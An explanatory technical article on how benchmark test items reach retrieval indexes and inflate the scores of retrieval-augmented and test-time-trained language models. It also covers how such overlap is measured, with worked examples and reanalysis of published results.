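# Benchmark contamination through retrieval: how test text in a retrieval index inflates scores, and how to detect and exclude it

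## How retrieved text is used at test time, and what counts as contamination

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items that researchers use to compare language models. Some models search a large store of documents during the test and use what they find. If the store holds the test items or close copies of them, part of the score comes from copying. Researchers call this benchmark contamination through retrieval.

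Suppose a test includes this multiple-choice question: "A baker moves dough from a warm kitchen into a refrigerator at 5 °C. What happens to the yeast? (A) It dies. (B) It ferments more slowly. (C) It begins to release oxygen. (D) It stops needing sugar." A teacher had earlier put the same question on a revision page, with the four options and "Answer: B" underneath. A web crawler, a program that downloads pages in bulk, saved the page, and a research group later built a searchable store from the crawl. During the test, the test program searches the store for the question and gets back the teacher's page, because hardly any other text resembles the question so closely. The program pastes the page above the question and passes both to the model. The model outputs B, and the grading script marks it correct, just as it would for a model that had worked out what cold does to yeast.

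*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one such web page. It reproduces a question about credit periods from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and ends with "Ans: A".

### From corpus to index

The store usually comes from a pretraining corpus, the text on which a model first learns to predict words. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an 825 GiB corpus built from 22 sources. Filtered web pages made up 227 GiB, and the rest included medical papers, books, court opinions, computer code, Stack Exchange questions and answers, and emails from the energy company Enron.

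To turn a corpus into a retrieval index (also called a datastore), the builder splits it into pieces and computes an embedding for each one. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Hardt and Sun (2024) computed a 1,024-number embedding for each of the 210 million sequences in the Pile's training set, as they describe in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. At test time, the system embeds the query in the same way and retrieves the texts whose embeddings are closest to the query's. This is called nearest-neighbour search, and the retrieved texts are the query's neighbours.

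One common measure of closeness is squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. Identical texts are at distance zero, and a page that adds only a short answer to the question should be very close to the question. Nearest-neighbour search is therefore good at finding copies, even when that isn't its purpose. It can still miss some, however. Hardt and Sun embedded only the beginning of long sequences, so a question printed deep inside a book would not have affected whether the search returned that book.

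### How retrieved text reaches the prediction

The simplest method, used in the example, puts the neighbours in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, and leaves the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Shao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, put the three best matches first, then five worked examples, then the question. This works with any model that accepts text, but the model may ignore the retrieved text, so an answer can leak into the prompt without affecting the score. Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, found that retrieval changed 28.1% of one model's answers on MMLU. They suspected that where retrieval failed to help, the model had mostly ignored the added text.

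*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a model whose network has built-in layers for using retrieved text. RETRO splits its input into chunks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each chunk, it fetches similar chunks from the index, along with the 64 tokens that followed each one in its original document. A small separate network encodes this text. Extra attention layers in the main network weigh the encoded tokens by their relevance to the current position and use them to predict the following chunk.

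The continuation matters for contamination because, when a neighbour is a copy of the chunk just processed, its continuation is the text the model must predict next. When Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO the opening lines of *Hamlet*, the search returned the play and the model continued with Shakespeare's dialogue. With retrieval switched off, the model made up its own dialogue and kept repeating the line "Approach me not".

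A different design leaves the network alone and changes only its output. In Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues' *Generalization through Memorization* (2019), the datastore of the kNN-LM has one entry for every token of the stored text: an embedding of the words leading up to the token, and the token itself. At each step the system finds the entries whose preceding words most resemble the current ones (1,024 of them in the experiments). Each entry adds weight to its own token, and the weight shrinks as the distance grows. The system scales these weights into a probability and mixes it with the model's own:

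p(y | x) = λ · p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y | x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a candidate for the next token, and λ is the weight given to the neighbours. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, λ = 0.25 worked best. Suppose that on the baker's question the model alone gives A a probability of 0.40 and B 0.30, and the entries from the teacher's page give A 0.10 and B 0.90. After mixing, A has 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.325 and B has 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.45, so the answer changes from A, which is wrong, to B, which is right.

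Repetition strengthens this effect. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) points out that a token has one entry for each time it occurs in the stored text. A page copied by forty websites therefore supplies forty sets of entries. Khandelwal and colleagues found that their method helped most with facts, names and near-duplicates of stored sentences.

In test-time training, the system briefly trains the model on the retrieved neighbours before each test item, adjusting its weights by small gradient steps that make the neighbours' text more probable. Hardt and Sun call their version test-time training on nearest neighbours (TTT-NN) and restore the original weights after every item. If one of the neighbours contains the test question and its answer, the model trains on both just before it has to answer.

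### Contaminated index, contaminated weights

Index contamination is the presence of test text, or close copies of it, in the retrieval index. Weight contamination is the change in a model's weights caused by training on test text. Much of the literature covers only weight contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026), for example, defines a contaminated model by its training data, so a model with clean training data counts as clean even if its retrieval index contains test text.

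Either can occur without the other. Suppose the model finished training in 2023, the teacher posted the page in 2025, and the evaluator built the index from a crawl made in 2026. The index contains the page, but the weights cannot reflect it. Suppose instead that the page was in the training data and the evaluator's index holds only Wikipedia. The search returns an encyclopedia article on yeast, but the model may still answer B from what it retained of the teacher's page. In Hardt and Sun's experiments, as in the first case, the index contained text that the models had not trained on. It covered the whole Pile training set, including parts, such as the GitHub code, that were not in the training data of the GPT-2 models they tested.

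Test text is often in both the pretraining data and the index. Fang and colleagues used the same datasets for both, and found that they contained 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500, a set of competition problems. In such a set-up, comparing scores with and without retrieval measures only what the index adds, because the score without retrieval already includes the effect of any test text the weights retained. Deleting pages with test text from the index doesn't remove it from the weights either.

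It is less clear how far the effect of weight contamination spreads beyond the copied items. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) tested models pretrained on data with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the MATH test set. The gains vanished when the problems were reworded or their numbers changed, which suggests memorisation. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that gains did spread on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They fine-tuned a model on copies of half the items, with reasoning steps added by a stronger model, and accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. The added reasoning may explain the difference.

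If weight contamination can raise scores on questions that have no copy anywhere, it is hard to attribute to particular questions. Contamination through an index is easier to trace because an evaluator can log what the search returned for each question.

### Accuracy and bits per byte

Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly without retrieval, an accuracy of 60%. Retrieval corrects 50 of its mistakes and introduces no new ones, so accuracy rises to 65%. If 30 of the 50 corrections came from pages like the teacher's, copying accounts for three of the five percentage points gained.

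Many retrieval experiments use no questions at all. They give the model ordinary documents and measure how well it predicts each token from the ones before it. A token to which the model gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so one bit at a probability of 1/2 and three bits at 1/8. Bits per byte is the total cost of a text divided by its length in bytes, and lower is better. Gao and colleagues compute it from the average loss per token, ℓ, which is the same cost in natural logarithms:

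bits per byte = (L_T / L_B) · ℓ / ln 2

L_T is the length of the text in tokens and L_B is its length in bytes. GPT-2's tokenizer averages 0.29335 tokens per byte across the Pile, so a loss of 2.4 comes to 0.29335 × 2.4 / 0.693, or about 1.02 bits per byte. Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even when their tokenizers differ. *Byte Language Models* (2026) still uses this formula.

A few copies can change this average noticeably. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.00 bit per byte on each of 100 test documents of equal length. If the index holds copies of five of them, and retrieving a copy lowers the loss to 0.10, the average becomes (95 × 1.00 + 5 × 0.10) / 100 = 0.955. This is an improvement of 4.5% with no change on the other 95 documents. Partial copies also lower the average, since a neighbour that shares one licence notice with a test document lowers the loss on that notice. Accuracy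 changes only when an answer changes between right and wrong.

### What a neighbour can share with a test item

A neighbour may overlap with a test item to four degrees. For the baker's question they look like this:

| What the neighbour shares | Example |
|---|---|
| The topic | An article on how bakeries store dough |
| The source passage | The textbook paragraph on yeast and cold from which the examiner wrote the question |
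| The question | A worksheet with the question and its options but no key |
| The question with its answer | The teacher's revision page |

Retrieval is meant to supply text on the same topic. The dispute is about everything below that row.

The last row is the least controversial. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) separates "input contamination", where a corpus contains only the test question, from "input-and-label contamination", where it also contains the answer, and treats a test set with input-and-label contamination as unfit for evaluation. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) gives examples of both from MMLU, and rates the question alone as a lower risk that can still give an unfair advantage. That rating concerns training data. A prompt already contains the question, so a second copy without the answer should add little beyond whatever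 text surrounds that copy.

Xu and colleagues measured how often leaked benchmark questions appear with their answers. They searched for questions by exact wording, selected those with at least 80% of their text in a corpus, and had a language model sort the matches. In DCLM-baseline, a filtered web corpus of 17 terabytes, 82.6% of these questions appeared with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format, 2.1% with the answer in ordinary prose, and 10.9% with no answer. In an unfiltered crawl from January 2025, 30.2% appeared with no answer. Questions that leak word for word therefore usually appear with their answers, but a search by exact wording cannot find source passages or reworded questions.

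Rewording does not change the degree of overlap. A forum post with the question "Will the fridge kill my yeast?" and the reply "No, it just slows it down" contains the baker's question and its answer in almost entirely different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call such a text a semantic duplicate, meaning that learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. They also tested whether a shared topic has the same effect by fine-tuning on the non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were closest to the MuSR items, and accuracy barely changed. This is weak evidence for distinguishing a shared topic from a shared question, because even the closest texts had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 is the maximum.

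For agents that search the live web, *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) divides leaks differently, into benchmark metadata, question context and explicit answers. Metadata here means a search result whose URL reveals the benchmark's name or a question's identifier. The scheme has no category for the source passage, the case people disagree about most.

For some benchmarks, the search is supposed to find the source passage. Annotators took the answers to Natural Questions, a set of search-engine queries, from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so Shao and colleagues call Wikipedia "exactly the right datastore for this task". Fang and colleagues removed overlapping documents for MMLU and Math-500 but not for SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, citing the nature of the task. Retrieval raised one small model's SimpleQA score from 1.5% to 74.0%. Whether finding the source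 is a legitimate skill depends on what a benchmark is supposed to measure, and this is harder to decide for an exam question about yeast than for a factual query.

These distinctions mostly disappear in a language-modelling test, because each token is in effect the answer to the text before it. A copy of the test document therefore contains both the question and the answer, and a retrieved neighbour that only quotes the same source contains part of both.

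## How benchmark text gets into a retrieval index

Nobody has to put test questions into an index on purpose, because the web crawls and public datasets behind it already contain some.

### Web pages

Some benchmarks use text that was already online. AIME-2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition, and the Art of Problem Solving website publishes the competition's papers. Xu and colleagues found three of the problems in a web crawl from January 2025 and traced one to a page on that site that also gave the answer. For SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, they searched for the paragraphs and found 40.1% of them in DCLM-baseline. Such overlap is expected because many websites copy Wikipedia.

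Other pages quote a benchmark after its release. One blog post reprints, with permission, a question from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A research paper in the Pile uses a question from OpenbookQA, a school science test, as its worked example. The question asks what a red-tailed hawk is most likely to swoop down on, and the paper gives the answer, a gecko, in an ordinary sentence. Pages like these usually leak only a question or two, but a quiz site can leak many more. The MMLU question about credit periods came from such a site, and Xu and colleagues treat the overlap as a coincidence. The site and the benchmark may have used the same textbook.

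The pages in an index depend heavily on the crawl it was built from. Xu and colleagues found 2.7% of SQuAD's paragraphs in the January 2025 crawl and 33.0% in another from the same quarter. For ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, the share was 11.9% in the first crawl and 4.0% in the second. Finding no benchmark text in one crawl is therefore weak evidence that the next will be free of it.

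### Datasets that contain other datasets

Web pages mostly leak a few questions at a time, but a public training dataset can contain a whole benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a search for benchmark text in the data for midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected text. Much of the overlap was in existing collections such as Flan and Nemotron, often as a complete validation or test split. Flan's makers had inserted benchmark items into templates, which left the question and answer intact with new wording between them. The search also found all of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

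That search covered midtraining and the stage after it. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles, in the same model's reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed the error. Leaked test text like this enters a retrieval index when someone indexes the training data, as Fang and colleagues did with every dataset they had pretrained on.

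People also make new datasets out of old benchmarks. Most of the GSM8K questions that Xu and colleagues found on the web came from one dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The dataset's creators had put mistakes into the solutions to test whether models detect them. A model that retrieves one of these records gets the exact test question with a wrong answer in place of the correct one, which might even lower its score.

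Synthetic data, or text written by a language model, is a less visible route. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents the training data of six open models, including about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. To produce some of this synthetic data, the developers built a search index over their own web text. They took questions from Quora and from Natural Questions (itself a benchmark), had a model write deeper follow-up questions, retrieved eight documents for each, and had another model write a new text based on them. This produced 1.1 billion documents. If a retrieved document contained a test question, every new text based on that document could repeat it. Nobody has traced a particular leak through this pipeline, but its output had the second-highest contamination rate in the training corpus.

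### Duplicates across a random split

Language-modelling test text can also enter an index through duplicate documents, because the corpus builder usually sets aside the test documents at random. If the builder sets aside one document in a thousand, and one of these has a duplicate elsewhere in the corpus, the chance that the duplicate stayed in the training part is 99.9%. If it did, an index of the training part will contain a copy of the test document, even though the builder kept the two parts separate.

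Xu and colleagues cite a count in which over 60% of the Pile's documents are duplicates. The share of test documents with a copy in the training set can be lower, because duplicates can fall on the same side of the split. This happens, for example, if a builder splits the corpus first and then repeats favoured sources. Hardt and Sun found near-exact matches at a much lower rate, about 4%, in their Pile index.

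### How much test text people have found

In November 2025, Fang and colleagues reported finding 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500 in about 1.2 trillion tokens of text. For *FLUX* (March 2026), Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues scanned about 62 million web documents for nine benchmarks and found overlap in only 243. In November 2026, the K2-Horizon developers reported matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset, with the highest rate in their instruction data with written-out reasoning. The rate was 0.01% or lower in 35 of the 37 datasets with any match.

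| Search | Text searched | Share of documents | Test items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Open pretraining datasets | Not given | 14.1% of MMLU, 32.0% of Math-500 |
| Xu and colleagues | DCLM-baseline | Not given | 27.7% of MMLU, 3.2% of Math-500 |
| Gowtham and colleagues | About 62 million web documents | 0.0004% | 517 items from nine benchmarks |
| *K2-Horizon* | Training data for six models | At most 0.026% in any category | 197,149 matches in 30 datasets; distinct items not given |

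The teams' figures differ mostly because they used different denominators. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains one copy of every question in a 1,000-question benchmark, each in its own document. Then 0.0001% of the corpus is contaminated, but so is 100% of the benchmark. The first figure is useful for deciding how much text to delete, and the second for judging whether to trust a score.

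Of the 243 documents in the FLUX figures, 117 overlapped with MMLU, affecting 322 of its items, or nearly three per document. MMLU's test split has about 14,000 questions, so if all 322 items belong to it, some 2.3% of the test was in a corpus that looked 99.9996% clean. The developers of *K2-Horizon* also found many matches in few documents, counting 5,218 matches with GSM8K's test split in just 966 documents. That split has 1,319 questions, so the average is about four matches per question, though some questions may have many matches and others none.

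The count also depends on the matching rule. With Xu and colleagues' cut-off of 80% of an item's text, the Pile contains 40 (8%) of the 500 passages they checked from CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. Another 189 passages fall between 20% and 80%, so a cut-off of 20% would have given 45.8%. Fang and colleagues counted a Math-500 problem if it shared a single run of 26 tokens with the text they searched. This may partly explain why their figure is ten times the one for DCLM-baseline, although they also searched six collections of mathematical text.

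Loose matching rules also flag text that isn't contamination. *DataComp-LM* (2024), which introduced DCLM-baseline, flagged pages containing a question's text and at least one of its answer options, and still got many false positives. One of Xu and colleagues' false matches was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurs in unrelated dialogue. Strict rules miss contamination. When Spiesberger and colleagues ran standard overlap filters on the semantic duplicates they had confirmed, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. A software fault can also produce a low count, as when the first version of the filter described in *Olmo 3* failed on SQuAD because of a preprocessing problem.

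### Why rare copies turn up in searches

Training uses documents in a corpus roughly in proportion to how common they are, while a search picks out the few that most resemble the query.

Take the FLUX corpus as it was before cleaning, and draw 20 documents at random. With p as the share of contaminated documents, the chance of drawing at least one is:

p = 243 / 62,000,000 ≈ 0.0000039

1 − (1 − p)²⁰ ≈ 20p ≈ 0.00008

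That is about a one in 13,000 chance of including a copy of any test item from the nine benchmarks. If a particular question has a single copy in the corpus, the chance that the copy is among the 20 is 20 / 62,000,000, or about one in three million.

If an evaluator embeds that question and retrieves its 20 nearest neighbours from the index, a page with the same wording should come first or nearly so. The size of the corpus hardly affects this result. Adding another 62 million clean documents would halve the odds of drawing the copy at random, but the search would still return it unless some of the new documents were closer to the question. An evaluator who searched the index for all 517 affected items could expect to retrieve copies of most of them. With 20 documents drawn at random for each item, the expected number of items whose copy is drawn is about 0.0002.

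Spiesberger and colleagues estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Twenty random examples would include a duplicate about 0.8% of the time, but when they searched by embedding, the top result was a duplicate for 90% of the items. The contrast was smaller for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, where the top result was a duplicate for 28% of the problems and the top 100 included one for about 77%. These duplicates were mostly reworded or more general versions of the task, which should be harder to find than verbatim copies.

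In training, copies at such low rates often have little visible effect. *DataComp-LM* removed the detected overlaps with MMLU and with HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining data. The model's scores did not fall. The Olmo 3 developers compared midtraining runs with and without contaminated data. Scores on some benchmarks were substantially higher with the contaminated data, but GSM8K scores were lower, even though the data contained the whole benchmark. They attributed the lower GSM8K scores to a mismatch between the format of the leaked problems and the format of the test.

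Neither result shows that the same data would be harmless in an index, where retrieval can place a copy of a test item in the model's input right before it answers, perhaps as one of only three documents. Shao and colleagues warn that contamination becomes a risk as a datastore grows to the scale of the internet, and they judged it impractical to scan all of theirs in advance for every possible test. However, the search can return a copy only for questions that have one in the index, so the share of such questions limits how much direct copying can add to an accuracy score. In the FLUX corpus, that limit would be low.

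### What can hide a copy from the search

The calculation assumes that the search finds the copy, but several common shortcuts make this less certain. For example, Hardt and Sun embedded only the start of long texts.

Approximate search can also miss copies. Fang and colleagues compared each query with every stored embedding, which is exact but takes a lot of computation. The K2-Horizon developers' index holds 4.0 billion passages, too many for this method. It groups them into 4,096 clusters and searches only the 256 nearest to the query. It also compresses each embedding from 768 numbers to 16 bytes, so the distances are only estimates. A verbatim copy should normally be in one of the nearest clusters, but other similar texts may rank above it.

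An evaluator can recover some of this accuracy by taking a long list of candidates from the approximate index and reranking them with exact distances. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), this reranking raised scores in nearly all cases. It also used a different embedding model with much longer embeddings, so exact distances may not explain the whole gain. If reranking helps retrieval find useful text, it should also help it find test questions.

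Passage length probably matters most for questions quoted in passing. A 60-token question makes up only 2% of a 3,000-token article, so an embedding of the whole article will mostly reflect the rest of the text. In an index of 128-token passages, like the one for K2-Horizon, the same question would fill almost half of its passage, unless a boundary split it. The GPQA question in the blog post is a chemistry problem quoted in the middle of a discussion of benchmark scores, so a search for it might well return ordinary chemistry pages first. The records derived from GSM8K are much easier to find because each one contains a single question and little else.

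## What test-time training does with a neighbour that copies the test text

In test-time training, every neighbour changes the model's weights before the model makes a prediction, whereas a model may ignore a copy of the test text in its prompt. Hardt and Sun's TTT-NN is a good case because they measured how many held-out documents had a near-exact match in their index and reported results for each of the Pile's 22 sources.

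### The procedure

TTT-NN handles each test document separately:

1. The system embeds the document. Hardt and Sun trained the embedding model for about one full pass over the Pile's training set, which proved important for the quality of the index.
2. The system fetches up to 50 nearest neighbours from the index of 210 million training sequences. Hardt and Sun spread the index over 180 servers, and a query took 1.35 seconds on average.
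3. The language model trains on the neighbours one at a time, from nearest to farthest, with one gradient step for each. If a neighbour is too long for the model, the system cuts it into chunks and takes one step per chunk.
4. The adapted model predicts the test document, and the evaluator records the bits per byte.
5. The system restores the original weights and moves on to the next document.

Most of the improvement came from the first 20 neighbours. The order also mattered in these experiments, as training from farthest to nearest gave significantly worse results.

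### Why a copy helps

Each training step makes one neighbour more probable. Whether it also makes the test document more probable depends on whether the two texts require similar changes to the weights.

Call the test document x and the neighbour z, and let p(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. The gradient ∇log p(z) contains one number per weight, which measures how fast log p(z) rises as that weight increases. A plain gradient step of size η adds η∇log p(z) to the weights. If the step is small, its effect on the test document is approximately:

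change in log p(x) ≈ η ∇log p(x) · ∇log p(z)

The dot means that corresponding numbers in the two gradients are multiplied and the products added up. The result is positive if the two texts mostly push the weights in the same directions, and close to zero if they have little in common. If z is an exact copy of x, the two gradients are identical, and the formula becomes:

change in log p(x) ≈ η ‖∇log p(x)‖²

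This is a sum of squares, so a small step on a copy can't make the test document less probable. Among neighbours whose gradients have the same length, none helps more than a copy. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues, 2024) describes the same approximation as a way to select training data by choosing the text whose gradient lines up best with that of the test text.

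Hardt and Sun used Adam, a training method that rescales the step for each weight. Its first step from a fresh start moves almost every weight by the same amount, up or down. By the same approximation, no neighbour can help more than a copy on this step, however long its gradient is. TTT-NN starts with the nearest neighbour, so a copy would normally be used for this first step.

For example, suppose a model predicts one of two outcomes and gives the correct one a probability of 0.20, for a loss of 2.32 bits. The logit, the number that the model converts into a probability, is ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logit is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. One gradient step of size 1 on a copy of the test text raises the logit to −0.59 and the probability to about 0.36, which reduces the loss to 1.48 bits. A second step on the same copy would reduce it to 0.96 bits.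 If the first step had been on a neighbour with the opposite outcome, the loss would have risen from 2.32 to 2.56 bits.

In a real copy this happens at every token, but all the tokens share the same weights and the steps are much smaller. The example therefore shows why copies help, but not by how much. Word-for-word overlap with neighbours matters for RETRO too, according to *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025), even though RETRO's weights stay fixed during the test.

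### The 2024 results

Hardt and Sun published their results in 2024 for models that were small even then. They tested 42,916 documents, a fifth of the Pile's test set. The table shows bits per byte after training on 50 neighbours, as a percentage of the value before training. GPT-Neo's developers had trained it on the whole Pile, while GPT-2's training data resembled only the Pile's web pages.

| Source | Small GPT-2 (117 million parameters) | GPT-2-large (774 million) | GPT-Neo (1.3 billion) |
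|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 82% | 80% | 96% |
| GitHub code | 36% | 26% | 75% |
| European Parliament (EuroParl) | 59% | 59% | 101% |
| Enron emails | 60% | 50% | 77% |
| DeepMind maths problems | 70% | 70% | 101% |
| Film subtitles | 82% | 65% | 72% |
| US patents | 85% | 76% | 84% |
| Grant abstracts (NIH) | 90% | 81% | 87% |
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| Books3 | 96% | 98% | 99% |

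Much of GPT-2's gain seems to come from learning unfamiliar kinds of text. On parliamentary proceedings and maths problems, both GPT-2 models improved by 30% or more, while GPT-Neo, which had already been trained on such text, got slightly worse. If copies had caused these improvements, GPT-Neo should have improved too, unless it had already memorised the copied documents.

On subtitles, patents and grant abstracts, GPT-Neo gained at least as much as small GPT-2 despite having trained on these sources, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the gains. The neighbours must have supplied something more specific, plausibly partial or complete copies of the test text. A film can have several subtitle files, and a renewed grant can keep most of its abstract, but Hardt and Sun did not check whether copies explain the gains.

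One comparison method is a simplified kNN-LM that mixes the neighbours' token frequencies into GPT-2-large's predictions with a weight of 2%. It can't reproduce a copied passage because the frequencies ignore word order, but it still lowered bits per byte on GitHub code from 1.95 to 1.06, compared with 0.51 for TTT-NN.

A weight of 0.02 can have a large effect when the model gives a common token a probability near zero. If a token makes up 10% of the neighbours' text, the mixture gives it a probability of at least 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, which limits its loss to about 9 bits. GPT-2-large must have given some common code tokens far lower probabilities than that. A large part of the GitHub gain therefore required only a rough estimate of which tokens are common in code.

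### How much near-exact copies could explain

Hardt and Sun looked up the nearest neighbour of each of 10,000 random documents from the Pile's validation set. For about 4% of them, the distance was below 0.0001, while other distances ranged up to about 3. The index excluded the validation and test sets, so the near-zero matches were training documents that duplicated validation documents.

The effect of such copies on the total has an upper limit. Let s be the share of the starting bits that belongs to copied documents, c the fraction of those bits left after training, and r the fraction left on all other documents. Then:

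after / before = s · c + (1 − s) · r

Suppose the copied documents held 4% of the bits, test-time training reduced their bits to zero, and nothing else changed. Then s = 0.04, c = 0 and r = 1, and the total falls to 96% of its starting value. Small GPT-2's total fell to 82%, so near-exact copies account for at most 4 of the 18 percentage points. Even with c = 0, the bits for the remaining documents must have fallen to 0.82 / 0.96, or about 85%, of their starting value.

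This calculation assumes that the test set has as many matches as the validation set and that copied documents hold an average number of bits. For copies to explain the entire gain, they would have to hold 18% of the bits, or 4.5 times the average per document. This could happen if they were unusually long, because long documents count for more in the pooled figure. But the book collections, which have some of the longest documents, showed little improvement. Books3 fell only to 96%, and BookCorpus2 rose to 102%.

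The 4% may also be inaccurate. The embeddings leave out the later parts of long documents, so two files with the same opening but different endings could count as a match. A copied program with a few changes in its opening lines might not count, even though the rest is identical. The 96% limit applies only to near-exact matches, and partial copies could explain more of the gain.

GPT-Neo's loss fell to 96% of its original value, the lowest that near-exact copies alone could have brought it. Such copies could therefore explain the whole average gain, but only if the loss on them fell almost to zero, which one small training step per neighbour is unlikely to achieve.

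The overall rate of 4% is even less informative about single sources. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated part of the experiment with 3,639 test documents from GitHub, 202 from Enron and 31 from EuroParl. If these counts also describe Hardt and Sun's sample, about 1,700 of its 42,916 documents had a near-exact match. If all 1,700 were GitHub files, 47% of the GitHub files would have a copy. That could lower the loss on GitHub code to 53% of its original value, still well above the 36% observed. The overall rate sets no useful limit for Enron or EuroParl, since every document from both sources could have a copy without pushing the rate above 4%.

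Hardt and Sun do not report a run with near-duplicates removed from the neighbours, or separate scores for documents with and without a match. They had the distances, so either would have been a small addition.

### The split control

They did run a control for a different problem. In the standard procedure, the query and the scored text are the same document, so the search uses words that the model has yet to predict. For example, if an email begins with lunch plans and ends with a gas contract, a search with the whole email can return other emails about gas contracts. Training on them then helps the model predict the ending with information it should not have.

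In the control, Hardt and Sun cut each document in half, searched with the first half and scored only the second. For very long documents, they searched with the longest opening passage the model could process and scored everything after it. With the split, small GPT-2's loss fell to 83% of its starting value, compared with 82% without it. On GitHub, it fell to 37% instead of 36%.

Hardt and Sun write that the results for single sources rarely changed by as much as 2%, but their charts show a few larger changes. Enron emails went from 60% to 65%, PubMed abstracts from 91% to 94%, and patents from 85% to 88%. Emails and abstracts are short, so the standard search would often have used the whole text. For long documents, it used only the beginning anyway, so the split made less difference to what it returned. Using the ending in the search therefore seems to have helped somewhat on short texts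 and very little overall.

The control does not address duplicates of a whole document. Suppose two Enron employees kept the same email, and one copy is in the test set and the other in the index. A search with the first half of the test copy returns the other copy, including its second half. The model then trains on the text that the evaluator will score. Copies could therefore help both with and without the split, so the similar results in the two cases are not evidence that copies were unimportant.

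### The reproduction

Zhou and colleagues reused Hardt and Sun's code and embedding model but trained on only 20 neighbours per document. For GPT-2-large, bits per byte on GitHub code fell from 1.954 to 0.527, or 27% of the starting value, almost the same as Hardt and Sun's 26%. Small GPT-2 improved less than in Hardt and Sun's experiments, falling to 51% on GitHub, compared with their 36%, and to 68% on EuroParl, compared with their 59%. GPT-Neo again improved on GitHub, to 73% in a run that stopped about four-fifths of the way through, and got worse on EuroParl, rising to 113%.

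They also tested R1-Distilled-Qwen-1.5B, a newer model trained for step-by-step reasoning. Its loss on the maths problems fell to 78% of its value before test-time training. The model's training data is not public, so it is unclear whether the model had already been trained on the Pile.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the differences from the original figures to the smaller number of neighbours. The size of the index may also have contributed. They describe starting their search server with "a single split" of the Pile, whose training set has 30 files, but they also describe a set-up with 30 servers. It is unclear which set-up produced the results.

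If they searched only one file, they had a 1 in 30 chance of finding a test document's duplicate when the training set contained just one, and the rate of near-exact matches would drop from 4% to roughly 0.13%. A fall to 27% would then be strong evidence that GPT-2-large's gain on code hardly depended on such copies. If they searched all 30 files, the result shows only that others can repeat the original experiment.

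The report describes no check for overlap and no split control. It recommends that authors save the neighbours retrieved for each test document, which would let others look for copies without rebuilding the index.

### SIFT and repeated steps on one neighbour

Hübotter and colleagues developed SIFT, a different way to choose the neighbours for test-time training. They noticed that the nearest neighbours often repeat each other, so later training steps add little new information. SIFT starts with the 200 nearest neighbours and makes 50 picks, each being the text that most reduces an estimate of the model's remaining uncertainty about the test document. It can pick the same text more than once.

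SIFT avoids wasting steps on neighbours that duplicate each other, but a neighbour that duplicates the test document gets more steps. This follows from the selection rule. Suppose SIFT has already picked a text n times and its embedding is identical to that of the test document. For any candidate, let c be the cosine similarity between its embedding and the test document's. SIFT's score for the candidate works out as:

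score = c² · (λ / (n + λ))² / (1 + λ − c² · n / (n + λ))

Here λ, set to 0.01 in the main experiments, balances relevance against variety. As c² increases, the numerator grows and the denominator shrinks, so a candidate with c = 1 always scores highest. SIFT will therefore take all 50 steps on the copy, or on several equally close copies. In the two-outcome example, 50 steps would raise the probability from 0.20 to about 0.98 and lower the loss from 2.32 to 0.03 bits. Ordinary TTT-NN would take only one step on the copy before moving on to other texts.

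Hübotter and colleagues tested SIFT on 1,812 documents from the part of the Pile without copyright restrictions. They compared it with the 50 nearest neighbours and with 50 steps on the single nearest neighbour. These are some of the results for small GPT-2, again as a percentage of the starting bits per byte:

| Source | 50 nearest neighbours | Nearest neighbour, 50 times | SIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
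| Grant abstracts (NIH) | 84.9% | 91.6% | 53.8% |
| US patents | 80.3% | 108.8% | 62.9% |
| GitHub code | 42.1% | 53.2% | 30.0% |
| Enron emails | 64.4% | 91.6% | 53.1% |
| Web pages | 90.4% | 148.8% | 87.5% |
| PubMed abstracts | 87.2% | 162.6% | 84.4% |
| ArXiv papers | 85.0% | 166.8% | 82.5% |
| All sources | 78.3% | 133.3% | 73.5% |

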